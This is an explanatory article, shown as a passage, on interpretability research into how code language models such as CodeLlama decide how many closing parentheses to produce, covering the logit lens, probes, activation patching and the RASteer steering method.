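# Whether code language models complete code by syntax or by meaning, and why it matters for deployment

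## What it means to complete code by syntax or by meaning

Code completion is the task of continuing a program that someone has begun to write. Programming editors have offered it since the 1990s by looking up the names and types that a program declares and listing those that fit at the cursor. A code language model is instead a neural network trained on source code to predict the next token, a short unit of text such as a word, a piece of a word or a run of punctuation. It has no built-in table of declared names or grammar of Python. Whatever it has learned of either in training is in a form that people cannot read directly.

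That leaves open what a correct completion rests on. Take this unfinished line of Python, an example from Miller, Rai and Yao (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion*:

```python
print(str(1
```

The continuation of `print(str(1` is `))`, and the finished line turns the number 1 into text and displays it. At least three different processes could produce those two brackets. The model might count the open brackets and close both. It might have some representation of what the line does, and end both calls because `str` has the one value it needs and `print` will have its result to display. Or it might only have memorised that `))` very often follows `print(str(` and a short argument in other people's code. The output alone doesn't show which process produced it. A longer line such as `print(str(str(str(1` might distinguish counting from memorisation,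 since counting gives four brackets there and the memorised pattern may well still give two.

Even this small exercise depends partly on meaning, because `print(str(1` could also continue with a `2` to print 12. Miller and colleagues therefore put a comment above each line describing what it should print. Once the comment establishes that the number is complete, the grammar determines how many closing brackets follow.

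Each model splits text into tokens in its own way, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *PatchLens*; Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for the word "Colosseum". CodeLlama, the model that Miller and colleagues studied, has a single token for `))`. It could in principle produce the same valid line by emitting `)` twice, but Miller and colleagues observed that when CodeLlama gets the line right, it emits the brackets together, so it has to choose how many to close with in one step. A lone `)` therefore counts as a wrong answer, even though Python's grammar allows it.

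CodeLlama is also an example of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on narrower data. In *Code Llama*, Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023) started from the weights of Llama 2, Meta's general-purpose language model, and trained the version with 7 billion parameters on another 500 billion tokens, about 85% of them from code. The model continued to predict tokens, but from different text. For most documents, they also took a section out of the middle and had the model predict it from the text on both sides. This training helps when the evidence comes after the gap, as when the model predicts a type annotation from later code that uses the variable. A separate version, Code Llama - Instruct, then received roughly 5 billion tokens of instruction tuning so that it would answer requests. People confuse the base and instruction-tuned versions. For example, Miller and colleagues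 introduce code language models as products of instruction tuning, but the checkpoint they examined, CodeLlama-7b-hf, is the base model.

### Four things a completion can get right

The counter and the process that follows what the line does use different kinds of knowledge, which have fairly settled names in programming languages. Syntax is the set of rules that determine whether a text is a well-formed program, whatever it does. Static semantics is meaning that a tool can check without running the program, such as whether each name refers to something in scope and whether the types fit. Program behaviour, or dynamic semantics, is the values and states the program passes through when it runs. Identifiers are the names a programmer chose for variables, functions and types. Whether a variable is called `words` or `a` makes no difference to how the program runs, but it matters to a reader and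 may affect a model that learned from human code.

A short function is enough to pull the four apart:

```python
def count_words(text: str) -> int:
    words = text.split()
    return len(words)
```

| Edit | What goes wrong | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the last bracket | Syntax: Python refuses to run the file | The names, and a reader's idea of the intention |
| Change `-> int` to `-> str` | Static semantics: a type checker reports a mismatch | Grammar and behaviour, since Python does not enforce the annotation |
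| Change `len(words)` to `len(text)` | Behaviour: the function counts characters | Grammar, types and names |
| Rename the function `count_lines` wherever it occurs | The hint in the name | Grammar, types and behaviour |

The third edit is the most worrying in practice because it passes parsing and type checking, so someone has to run the function or reason about it to find the fault.

The distinction between syntax and semantics is less clear in practice than in the table. Some accounts of programming languages treat scope and type checking as context-dependent parts of syntax. Compilers for Java and C# reject a program that reads a variable before giving it a value, yet this mistake is usually called a semantic error. Research on code models uses the terms loosely too. Miller and colleagues' paper uses "semantic" for the purpose that a comment describes and, a few pages later, for logical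 errors in generated code. If one team studies types and another studies the values that variables take at run time, both can report findings about semantics that have little bearing on each other. Readers therefore need to check which level an experiment varied.

Identifiers make trouble of their own, because they usually agree with everything else. Suppose a model has to continue `return len(` in the function above. It may answer `words` because it has followed the value from `text` through `split`. It may also answer `words` because the function's name has "words" in it. Researchers separate the two with a semantics-preserving edit, a change to the text of a program that leaves its behaviour the same. Consistent renaming is the standard one:

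```python
def f(b: str) -> int:
    a = b.split()
    return len(a)
```

A model that relied only on what the code does would complete both versions the same way, with `a` in place of `words`. If it answers `b` instead, it may have been relying partly on the old names, or the renamed function may be less like the code it was trained on. A correct answer does not prove that the model relied on what the code does, because `a` is also the variable the function assigned last. A model that always picks the latest variable would also get it right, without any notion of what `split` does.

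Miller, Rai and Yao ask how code language models make decisions internally, namely "how they use their (syntactic or semantic) knowledge". They say that people understand this poorly, which could lead to harm when the models are used in practice. Their experiments study only syntactic knowledge, for one kind of bracket in one model.

### The parts of a transformer

Determining whether a model completes code by syntax or by meaning requires examining its internals. CodeLlama is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and a few of its parts come up repeatedly in this research.

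A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then revises that vector layer by layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. It is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. It does no processing itself; the layers communicate through it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write a layer as two additions, where x is the residual stream:

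- x_mid = x + attention(x)
- x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

They leave out a normalisation step that rescales the vectors, as most work of this kind does. CodeLlama's 7-billion-parameter version repeats the pair 32 times.

The attention part consists of many heads working in parallel. Each head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one and cannot look ahead. Elhage and colleagues stress that a head does two separable jobs. One set of weights determines which positions it reads from, and another determines what it takes from them and how it adds that to the stream. In `print(str(1`, the model predicts the next token at the position of `1`, so attention heads must carry any information about the opening brackets to that position.

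The feed-forward part is made up of neurons and acts on each position separately. In Zhang and colleagues' notation, each neuron has a key k and a value v. It compares the stream with k to get an activation s, then adds s times v back to the stream. For example, a neuron's key might match "two calls still open" and its value might make `))` more likely. We would need experiments to find out whether CodeLlama contains such a neuron.

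After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an output matrix, W_U, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

### Right, encoded, used

Three kinds of finding often pass for one another in discussions of what a model "knows".

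The weakest test of whether a model completes code by meaning is whether its output is correct. Rozière and colleagues found that CodeLlama 7B solved 33.5% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks, at the first attempt, while Llama 2 7B solved 12.2%. Training on code clearly helped, but the scores don't show whether it did so by teaching the model grammar, what code does, or familiar names.

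A second finding is that the model encodes some information, meaning that a researcher can read it from the internal vectors. The third is that the model uses the information, meaning that changing it changes the output. The second finding does not establish the third. For example, CodeLlama's internal vectors could contain a readable count of open brackets, and the model could still produce `))` from the memorised pattern.

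The best-known demonstration that a model can encode information without using it comes from English text. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) studied BERT, an older model that fills in hidden words. From the vectors that feed BERT's word-prediction step, a simple classifier could tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Removing the directions in the vectors that carried this information barely changed BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing detailed part-of-speech information in the same way cut accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%, while removing an equal number of random directions left it at 56.5%. The vectors encoded both properties, but only part of speech seemed to matter at that point in the network. BERT may still have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

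Those accuracies come from sentences in which the model could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy slightly, by about 0.8 points for phrase beginnings and 1.5 for phrase ends. The removal method was also imprecise. *Amnesic Probing* used repeated projection, and *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports that random removal did more damage than this supposedly targeted method in two cases out of three. Mean projection and LEACE did not have this problem. The findings for any single property are therefore less certain than the original figures suggest, but the general point still holds that a model need not use information that can be read from it.

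### The tools and their limits

The logit lens treats the vector v at an intermediate layer as if it came from the last layer. It computes vW_U, the scores the model would produce if no later layer added anything. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes the final normalisation, LN, and writes the model's output probabilities as softmax(LN(v)W_U). The lens applies the same transformation at an earlier layer. Because the residual stream is a sum, the multiplication also works on the output of a single head or feed-forward layer. This variant is called direct logit attribution, and Miller and colleagues treat it and the logit lens as one method.

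A researcher can use the logit lens to find the layer at which `))` first becomes the top-ranked token. But Lincroft and colleagues warn that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token at all. A count of open brackets could easily be such information, since a number encoded in a vector need not resemble any bracket token. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for two models, BLOOM and GPT Neo, and that its readings are hard to interpret on other models because layers may represent the same feature differently. The tuned lens applies a learned correction for these differences before multiplying by W_U. Both lenses can also reveal information that never reaches the output. According to *What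 do your logits know?* (2026), researchers have used such projections to recover facts that a model had instructions not to reveal.

Often we want to compare two tokens. The logit difference does this by subtracting the logit of a chosen wrong token from the logit of the right one, here `))` minus `)`. A difference of d makes the right token *e* to the power d times as probable as the wrong one, so a difference of 2 makes it about seven times as probable. The subtraction cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as a component that favours closing brackets in general. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust this measure over the alternatives when they disagree. Each component adds to the logit difference more or less directly, whereas a two-point rise in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on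 the starting probability.

The logit difference between the right and wrong tokens can mislead because it grows both when the right token's logit rises and when the wrong token's logit falls. An intervention that damages the model generally may therefore look like an improvement. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately. The choice of wrong token also matters, because a component that separates `))` from `)` may not help separate `))` from `)))`.

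A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some property from a model's internal vectors. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes it as a function g from the representation at layer l, f_l(x), to a property z. For code, z might be the bracket depth, the type of a variable or its current value. A good score shows that the property is recoverable from the vectors by a classifier of that kind. It may say more about the classifier than about the model. Probes do respectably even on vectors from randomised networks, and a flexible one can memorise its training examples. One control is to shuffle the labels, train the probe again and subtract, which gives a quantity called selectivity:

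selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

A powerful enough probe could parse the code itself rather than detect structure the model already represents. Simple linear probes tend to be less prone to this problem than complex ones. The risk is greater for code than for English because a program's grammatical structure follows from its text by fixed rules. Even a high probe score doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov recounts an experiment in which probes found a property in models whose training task did not require it.

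To test use, researchers intervene. They change an internal vector and see what happens to the output. The commonest careful way is activation patching, which needs two inputs that differ in one respect. Say the first program is `x = 5` and the second `x = 3`, each followed by the line `print(x)  # prints`, so that the model should continue with the value:

1. Run the model on the first program and save its internal vectors.
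2. Run it on the second, but at one layer and one token position put in the vector saved from the first.
3. Compare the logits of `5` and `3` with those of an undisturbed run.
4. Repeat for other layers, positions or individual heads.

If the output moves from 3 towards 5, the vector carried enough of the difference between the two programs to change the answer. This doesn't show whether the model follows the assignment or copies the only digit in the program, because both would give the same result. A second pair of programs would help distinguish them, with `x = 3` and `y = 5` in both programs and only the name inside `print` changed. The level of meaning a patching experiment tests depends much more on the inputs the researcher chose than on the patching.

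Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two tests. Putting vectors from a working run into a spoiled one tests whether they are enough to restore the behaviour, while putting spoiled vectors into a working run tests whether the behaviour needs the originals. The results can differ. Restoring one head does nothing if the answer depends on two heads at once, and spoiling one does nothing if either is enough. Lincroft and colleagues take an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information was elsewhere, but in both of these cases the output stays the same even though the head carries relevant information. Real models do contain backup heads that take over when another fails. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, which made the original head look much less important than it was.

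Patching many components at once can support the larger claim that a subset of the model's parts and connections, called a circuit, is sufficient for a behaviour. Researchers seldom show that the circuit is the smallest one that suffices, and the claim covers only the kinds of input they tested.

Researchers use steering to push a model's output one way, either by adding a chosen direction to the residual stream or by scaling a head or neuron up or down. They choose the direction themselves rather than taking a vector from another run. In the simplest form, x becomes x + αd, where d is the direction and α its strength. Zhang and colleagues distinguish steering from localising, which means finding the components that cause a behaviour, and criticise earlier surveys for blurring the two. Successful steering shows that a direction can control the output, but not that the model normally relies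 on it, because a strong enough push may produce `))` by a route the model never uses without steering.

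## How CodeLlama closes parentheses, and why it sometimes miscounts

Miller and colleagues tested whether CodeLlama 7B could correctly close 168 unfinished lines of Python. Each line calls `print` on a nest of `str`, `list` or `set` calls around a number, and opens between 2 and 12 parentheses. Some lines already close a few of them. For example, the prompt `print(list(list(tuple([2]))` opens four and closes two, so the right next token is `))`. A model that counted only the opening parentheses would answer `))))`.

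| Still to close | Prompts | Correct | Wrong token used for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 56 | 100% | `)` |
| Three | 84 | 76.2% | `))` |
| Four | 28 | 100% | `)))` |

CodeLlama got 88% right overall. It did worse with three parentheses than with four, but all 20 mistakes came on lines that opened nine to eleven, and no line in the four-parenthesis group opened more than eight. The accuracies are therefore better evidence about the effect of deep nesting than about the difference between three parentheses and four. Miller and colleagues could not balance the number of opening parentheses across the groups, because CodeLlama's tokeniser determines how a run of closing parentheses splits into tokens.

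Miller and colleagues conjecture that deep nesting causes mistakes because CodeLlama has to count the opened parentheses, count the closed ones and subtract, which gets harder as the numbers grow. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) proposes a more general cause, which is that models direct their attention imprecisely when a task involves many similar tokens. A line with nine copies of `str(` would be an example. The two ideas are compatible, since imprecise attention could cause the miscounts. But depth can't be the whole explanation, because CodeLlama made no mistakes at twelve opening parentheses, the most in the dataset.

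The task also depends on more than syntax, because each prompt has a single right answer only when the comment above the line is taken into account. Under `#print a string 12`, for example, CodeLlama must identify the `12` in the code as complete before the rule about closing parentheses can determine what comes next. It might do this by matching the digits to those in the comment, which takes very little understanding of the comment, but Python's grammar doesn't require them to match.

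### Where the answer forms

Miller and colleagues applied the logit lens at each of CodeLlama's 32 layers (numbered 0 to 31). When the answer was `))`, that token typically entered the top ten predictions at layer 18, ranked first at layer 25 and stayed there. With three or four parentheses to close, the correct token ranked first only in the last few layers. CodeLlama may still have computed the number earlier, in a form that the lens can't detect.

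The function names also affected the timing. With `list` or `set`, the residual stream began to favour `))` over `)` around layer 18. Lines with `str` did so only when the nesting was deep, and short `str` lines depended less on the middle and later layers. Python closes `list(` and `str(` the same way, so a process that followed only the grammar should treat them alike. Perhaps `print(str(` is so common in code that earlier layers can already supply its usual ending.

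Attention and feed-forward layers both contributed, with attention contributing at least as much. The biggest contributions came from layers 27 and 30 for two parentheses, layers 30 and 31 for three, and layers 31 and 26 for four. The largest negative contributions for two and three parentheses came from feed-forward layers.

A few heads accounted for most of the attention layers' contribution to closing the parentheses. Miller and colleagues describe two in detail, L30H0 (head 0 in layer 30) and L27H24 (head 24 in layer 27). Both attend mainly to the innermost function call that is still open. For example, in `print(str(str(str(str(1))` the last two calls are closed, so the second `str` is the innermost open call, and L27H24 attends most to it.

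Miller and colleagues interpret this as tracking how many parentheses the line has closed. But the attention pattern only picks out a place in the line, not a number. The number might come from nesting depth. In that example, the second `str` is three calls deep, and three parentheses are still to be closed. If an earlier layer had written the depth into the vector at each function name, a head could find the innermost open call and copy its depth, without subtracting anything. The attention patterns are consistent with this, but they don't show that earlier layers write the depth there.

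L30H0 promotes the right number of closing parentheses in all three groups. L27H24 promotes `))` in all three, so it helps when the answer is two and hurts when it is three or four. Miller and colleagues call this failure "incorrect knowledge association", meaning that the head attends to the right place but promotes the wrong token.

The measurements support this less firmly than the description suggests. The comparison token always has one parenthesis fewer than the right answer, so a head that always favoured longer runs of parentheses would score well in every group without tracking anything. L27H24's scores do imply a peak at two, since it favours `))` over `)`, `))` over `)))` and `)))` over `))))`. But the dataset has no prompts that need a single parenthesis, so it can't show whether L27H24 favours two regardless of how many are needed.

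Miller and colleagues also didn't intervene on either head, so they can't say what CodeLlama would do without it. Direct logit attribution misses heads that work by passing information to other heads. Attention patterns are even weaker evidence. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review of experiments that remove or alter heads, reports that heads with readable patterns are often dispensable, while some critical heads do things that nobody can interpret. Miller and colleagues studied both heads in the base model, and the heads may behave differently in the instruction-tuned version.

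### Judging every component

Several members of the same group followed this up with a larger study. Rai, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, examined seven models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. Only CodeLlama is a code language model in the strict sense; the other six are general-purpose models that have seen some code. All seven have single tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, which gives four groups of prompts:

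```python
#print the string 123
print(str(str(123
```

Here the answer is `)))`. The other groups have zero, one or three `str` calls, and the number in the prompt varies between 100 and 999. Each group has 350 prompts for finding good components, 150 for choosing settings and 150 for the final test.

Rai and colleagues then evaluated each attention head and feed-forward neuron as if it were a small model. They used two procedures, both starting from the token scores that direct logit attribution gives.

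Algorithm 1 marks a component correct on a prompt if the right token scores at least as high as each of the other three closing tokens. Averaging these results over many prompts gives the component's accuracy for each group. A component with at least 70% accuracy in more than one group counts as part of a "sound mechanism", and the rest count as faulty.

Algorithm 2 tests which tokens a component promotes. A token counts as promoted if its score is at least half the component's highest score for any token, so one component can promote several tokens at once. Recall is how often the component promotes a token when that token is correct, and precision is how often the token is correct when the component promotes it. A head that promoted `))` on every prompt would have perfect recall for `))` but only 50% precision, because a different token is correct on half of the prompts in each comparison.

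The criterion requires success in more than one group because a head with a fixed preference for `))))` would score 100% whenever that is the answer, without counting. Many heads in the "one group" column below may be of this kind.

| Model | Accuracy, three to close | Accuracy, four to close | Attention heads | Accurate in one group | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% | 144 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
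| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% | 384 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% | 720 | 18 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% | 1,200 | 38 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 100% | 83% | 1,024 | 23 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 1% | 1,024 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 98% | 87% | 1,024 | 27 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

All seven models were at or near 100% accuracy with one or two parentheses to close. Only one head, CodeLlama's L30H0, passed in all four groups. It was right almost every time, more often than CodeLlama as a whole, which averaged 96%. L30H0's results also address the doubt about Miller and colleagues' comparison token, because a head that merely preferred longer runs of parentheses would fail when the answer is `)`. L27H24 is less rigid than it first looked. It passes for one parenthesis as well as two, so it doesn't always promote `))`.

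The most informative comparison in the table is between Llama 2 and CodeLlama, because CodeLlama is Llama 2 with continued training on code. Accuracy with four parentheses went from 1% to 87%. Some of the same heads are involved in both models. L30H0 already passes the 70% threshold for two and three parentheses in Llama 2. L31H22 passes only for four in Llama 2, and for three and four in CodeLlama. Training on code seems to have improved components that Llama 2 already had, rather than building a bracket counter from scratch. The threshold could exaggerate the change, since a head that moved from 69% to 71% would appear to be new.

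### What a single neuron can and cannot do

CodeLlama's 131,072 feed-forward neurons generalise much less. Rai and colleagues kept only those with a closing token among the 50 tokens they promote most or the 50 they suppress most. Of these, 852 passed in one group of prompts, six in two groups and none in more.

Ties aside, a neuron can be right in at most two groups. A neuron with value v and activation s adds s(v · w_t) to the score of token t, where w_t is that token's column in the output matrix. Only s depends on the input, so each neuron ranks the four closing tokens in a fixed order, which reverses when s is negative. Only the first or last token in that order can therefore get the largest contribution from the neuron. An attention head has no such limit because it can copy different content from different places.

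Neuron L19N11 in CodeLlama can promote tokens from either end of its ranking, depending on the sign of its activation. The token `)` is near the bottom, and `)))` and `))))` are both near the top. When the line needs one closing parenthesis, the activation averages −1.04, and the negative sign makes the neuron promote `)` instead of suppressing it. When the line needs four, the activation averages 1.29, and the neuron promotes `))))` but also `)))`, which is wrong there.

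Rai and colleagues call this noisy promotion, and they found it in almost every component. Most components had low recall and low precision. A few had high recall, but practically none had high precision, so even the useful components tend to promote wrong answers along with the right one. The model's choice depends on the sum of the components' contributions.

### How several faulty heads outvote a sound one

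Suppose the line is `print(str(str(123`, which needs `)))`, and only four heads matter. These scores are invented:

| Head | `)` | `))` | `)))` | `))))` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound head | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Faulty head A | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Faulty head B | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Faulty head C | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.5 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 2.2 |

The sound head raises the score of the correct answer, `)))`, by 2.0 relative to `))`. The three faulty heads raise the score of `))` relative to `)))` by 1.2, 0.6 and 0.8, a total of 2.6. The final score for `))` is therefore 0.6 higher, which makes it about 1.8 times as probable as `)))`.

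Head B also illustrates noisy promotion. It gets the prompt wrong under Algorithm 1 because it scores `))` highest. It still counts as promoting `)))` under Algorithm 2, because its score for that token, 1.0, is more than half its top score of 1.6. The sound head promotes both `))))` and the right token.

Multiplying the sound head's output by 1.5 raises the total for `))` to 6.6 and the total for `)))` to 7.0, so the model answers correctly. Any multiplier above 1.3 would be enough. This correction works without teaching the model a new rule or removing the faulty heads.

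### RASteer

Rai and colleagues turned this idea into a method called RASteer, short for ranking and steering:

1. Run the model on the training prompts and use Algorithm 1 to find each component's accuracy in each group.
2. Rank components by the number of groups in which they reach 70%.
3. Break ties with Algorithm 2. The best results came from the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R).
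4. Take the top k components and multiply their outputs by a fixed number between 1.1 and 2.0, chosen on a separate set of prompts.
5. Test the model on new numbers in the same templates.

The method scales the same heads at every token position and for every prompt, because in real use nobody knows in advance how many parentheses a line needs.

When Rai and colleagues scaled five of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads, its accuracy with three parentheses rose from 0% to about 100%. Scaling ten heads was enough to reach about 100% with four parentheses too. With up to 60 heads scaled, all the models reached about 100% in every group, except GPT-2 Small with four parentheses. Scaling neurons had much less effect, and scaling 60 of them did not improve GPT-2 XL's accuracy with three parentheses.

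To check for damage, they scaled the top 20 heads in the three largest models and ran HumanEval. The benchmark has 164 problems, so each one is worth about 0.6 percentage points.

| Model | Before | After | Change in problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 30.48% | 29.87% | −1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 11.58% | 17.07% | +9 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 10.36% | 10.97% | +1 |

The changes for CodeLlama and Pythia are too small to be meaningful. Llama 2's gain is more interesting because it was the weak model at four parentheses, but ordinary solutions rarely need four in a row, and Llama 2 may have originally failed the nine extra problems for other reasons. When Rai and colleagues scaled up to 60 heads, CodeLlama and Pythia lost 1 to 1.5 points. The method therefore seems fairly harmless when applied to a few heads, but it didn't make CodeLlama better at programming.

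RASteer's failure on GPT-2 Small remains unexplained. Only one of GPT-2 Small's heads is accurate with four parentheses, but the same is true of GPT-2 Medium, where RASteer works. Rai and colleagues also compared the F1 scores of the top 60 heads in both models and found them similar. So neither a shortage of good heads nor an excess of noise accounts for the difference. Sixty heads is also 42% of GPT-2 Small's heads, so intervening on that many is not very targeted.

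### Does the explanation hold up?

Rai and colleagues conclude that models make these errors because faulty mechanisms overshadow sound ones, not because sound ones are missing. Part of this is true of any wrong answer. If the final score is a sum of contributions, a wrong token wins only when the contributions in its favour add up to more than those for the right token. Two claims needed evidence: that a failing model contains components with the right answer, and that strengthening them fixes the output. The GPT-2 XL result is good evidence for both, at least on these prompts.

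The prompts themselves could explain some of that success. None of the parentheses in these lines are closed yet, so the answer always equals the number of opening parentheses, which is one more than the number of `str` calls. The answer also follows from the length of the prompt, because every number has three digits and CodeLlama reads each digit as a separate token, so all of the lines that need `)))` have the same number of tokens. A head that responded to length would look like a perfect counter. Miller and colleagues' lines are a better test because many of them already close some parentheses, and L30H0 favoured the right token over the next shorter one there too. But nobody has yet shown that L30H0 favours the right token over all three alternatives on lines of that kind.

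An activation patching experiment in the same paper avoids the problem of length. Rai and colleagues replaced one `(` with the single token `((`, which adds a parenthesis without lengthening the prompt, and then copied attention heads' outputs from the altered run into the original. This identified heads whose disturbance changes CodeLlama's answer. When they scaled up the heads that mattered most, CodeLlama needed only five to reach 100%. RASteer also needed five, three of which were the same, and scaling those three alone was enough to reach 100%. So the model uses some of the heads that push towards the right token, which direct attribution could not establish.

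The patching results are also evidence against a single bracket counter. In Pythia-6.9B, either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads raised accuracy to about 100%. In CodeLlama, a circuit that reproduced most of the correct token's score needed only 5 heads at particular positions for three parentheses but 152 for four, and both circuits also kept all the feed-forward layers. In GPT-2 Medium, amplifying ten RASteer heads gave about 100% accuracy, but also amplifying five heads that patching had marked as important at earlier positions reduced it to 4%, presumably because later components depend on those heads' output being at its normal strength.

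As Rai and colleagues acknowledge, that is a problem for RASteer, which treats the final score as a plain sum of contributions. In a transformer, the output of a head in layer 30 also changes what layer 31 does, and the final normalisation rescales all the contributions together. Some components may exist to suppress noise from others, and a ranking based on direct contributions would give them the wrong rank.

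Algorithm 1 also considers only four possible answers and ignores the rest of the vocabulary, so a head can count as correct on a prompt even if it promotes an unrelated token much more strongly. RASteer can only amplify an answer that some component already promotes. When Rai and colleagues tried it on arithmetic, Pythia-6.9B's multiplication accuracy rose from 14% to 35%, but GPT-2 XL stayed at 0% on addition and subtraction.

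### Later evidence on brackets and counting

A result from templates may not carry over to ordinary code. Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, studied a different behaviour, the tendency of code models to write Python. They measured how strongly ten models, including CodeLlama 7B, preferred one programming language over another. The base models scored about 1.6 on purpose-built prompts, on a scale that goes up to 2, but about 0.01 on naturally occurring code, because the model was rarely about to choose a language at the point of measurement. Kumar and colleagues also compared each circuit they found with random sets of components of the same size. When the search could keep only 12 components, just one circuit in 15 did better than chance. A random set of heads would be a useful comparison for RASteer as well, though five random heads seem unlikely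 to take GPT-2 XL from 0% to 100%.

How often bracket errors occur in ordinary generated code depends heavily on the model. *CodeEval* (2026) found that syntax errors made up only 1.8% of outcomes on average across the models it tested on Python tasks, and that faulty logic caused far more failures. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) found that parsing and type errors, counted together, fell from 27% with GPT-4 to 1% with Claude Opus 4.5 in code written for a verification tool. Users of current frontier models will seldom see the mistake this section explains.

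However, further training can bring it back. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) examined Python that would not parse, written by a base model and two versions of it with further training. Bracket errors caused 12% of these failures in the base model but more than 98% in the two trained versions, mostly through surplus closing brackets, as in `for i in range(1, len(numbers))):`. The surrounding code looked plausible. Rai and colleagues' account would suggest that training had strengthened components that promote longer runs of brackets, but parse errors alone can't confirm that.

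Models show a similar pattern when they count other things. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious et al., 2026) tested seven instruction-tuned models, with 14 to 72 billion parameters, by asking how many words were in a bracketed list. When a model answered wrongly, a probe could still read the true count from its internal vectors 85% to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% with shuffled labels. In Qwen 2.5 32B, the logit lens showed the right digit in the middle layers and a wrong one replacing it later. This fits the idea that the correct answer is present inside the model before a wrong one replaces it, although the model may not use the count that the probe reads.

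Ait Hou and colleagues tried a repair that worked less well than RASteer. Reversing and halving the output of one late feed-forward layer fixed 20% to 25% of the targeted errors in two Qwen models but only about 5% in Gemma 2 27B, which makes much the same mistakes. In one Qwen test it fixed 84 answers and broke 182. They conclude that a fix found in one model needs checking before anyone uses it in another. The same caution applies to L30H0, because that number doesn't identify a comparable head outside the Llama 2 family.

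*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the fullest account so far of how a language model tracks brackets. It studies Pythia-1B, a general-purpose model whose training data included source code, on strings of nested brackets of several kinds. Because the model had to close each bracket with the right kind, it could not rely on counting alone and needed something like a stack, a list in which the last bracket opened is the first closed.

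Ji and colleagues disabled each of the model's 144 attention heads and feed-forward layers in turn, then restored them one at a time to see which ones recovered the behaviour. They arrived at 26 components in five stages:

1. The first layer identifies each bracket.
2. Feed-forward layers and three heads in the next five layers update a record of which brackets are open.
3. Five later heads read which kind of bracket has to close next.
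4. One feed-forward layer turns this into a closing token.
5. The last three feed-forward layers adjust the final scores.

Removing the part of the vectors that held the record of open brackets cut Pythia-1B's accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random parts of the same size left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. Pythia-1B therefore uses this record. No one has shown as convincingly that CodeLlama uses its supposed count. The small model in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses a different process, estimating nesting depth by averaging over the preceding brackets.

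Ji and colleagues also found that a probe could read nesting depth from an untrained Pythia-1B with an R² of 0.864, where 1 would be perfect. Finding a readable bracket count in CodeLlama would therefore be weak evidence that the model had learned to count. By contrast, the R² for the distance back to the last unclosed bracket rose from 0.034 to 0.684 over Pythia-1B's training.

Pythia-1B's modest accuracy is partly due to the task. Opening brackets, which the rules usually allow at that point, made up 77% of its errors, and among closing brackets alone it ranked the right one first 86% of the time. The strings contained only brackets, so Ji and colleagues did not identify the circuit on natural text, where function names, comments and half-finished numbers would compete with it.

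## Complete circuits for quotes, nested lists and variable types

Bracket tracking is hard to isolate in CodeLlama or Pythia-1B because their components also do many other jobs. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained small Python models to be easier to analyze. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025) traces how these models predict three things: which quote mark ends a string, how many square brackets end a list, and whether `.add` or `+=` follows a variable.

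Ordinary transformers are dense, meaning nearly all their weights are nonzero. Each neuron reads from and writes to every channel of the residual stream, where a channel is one number in the stream's vector. Training can therefore spread a concept such as "inside a double-quoted string" over many channels, and one channel can carry pieces of many concepts. Gao and colleagues limited this by forcing most of the weights to be zero. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections and a researcher can trace them one by one.

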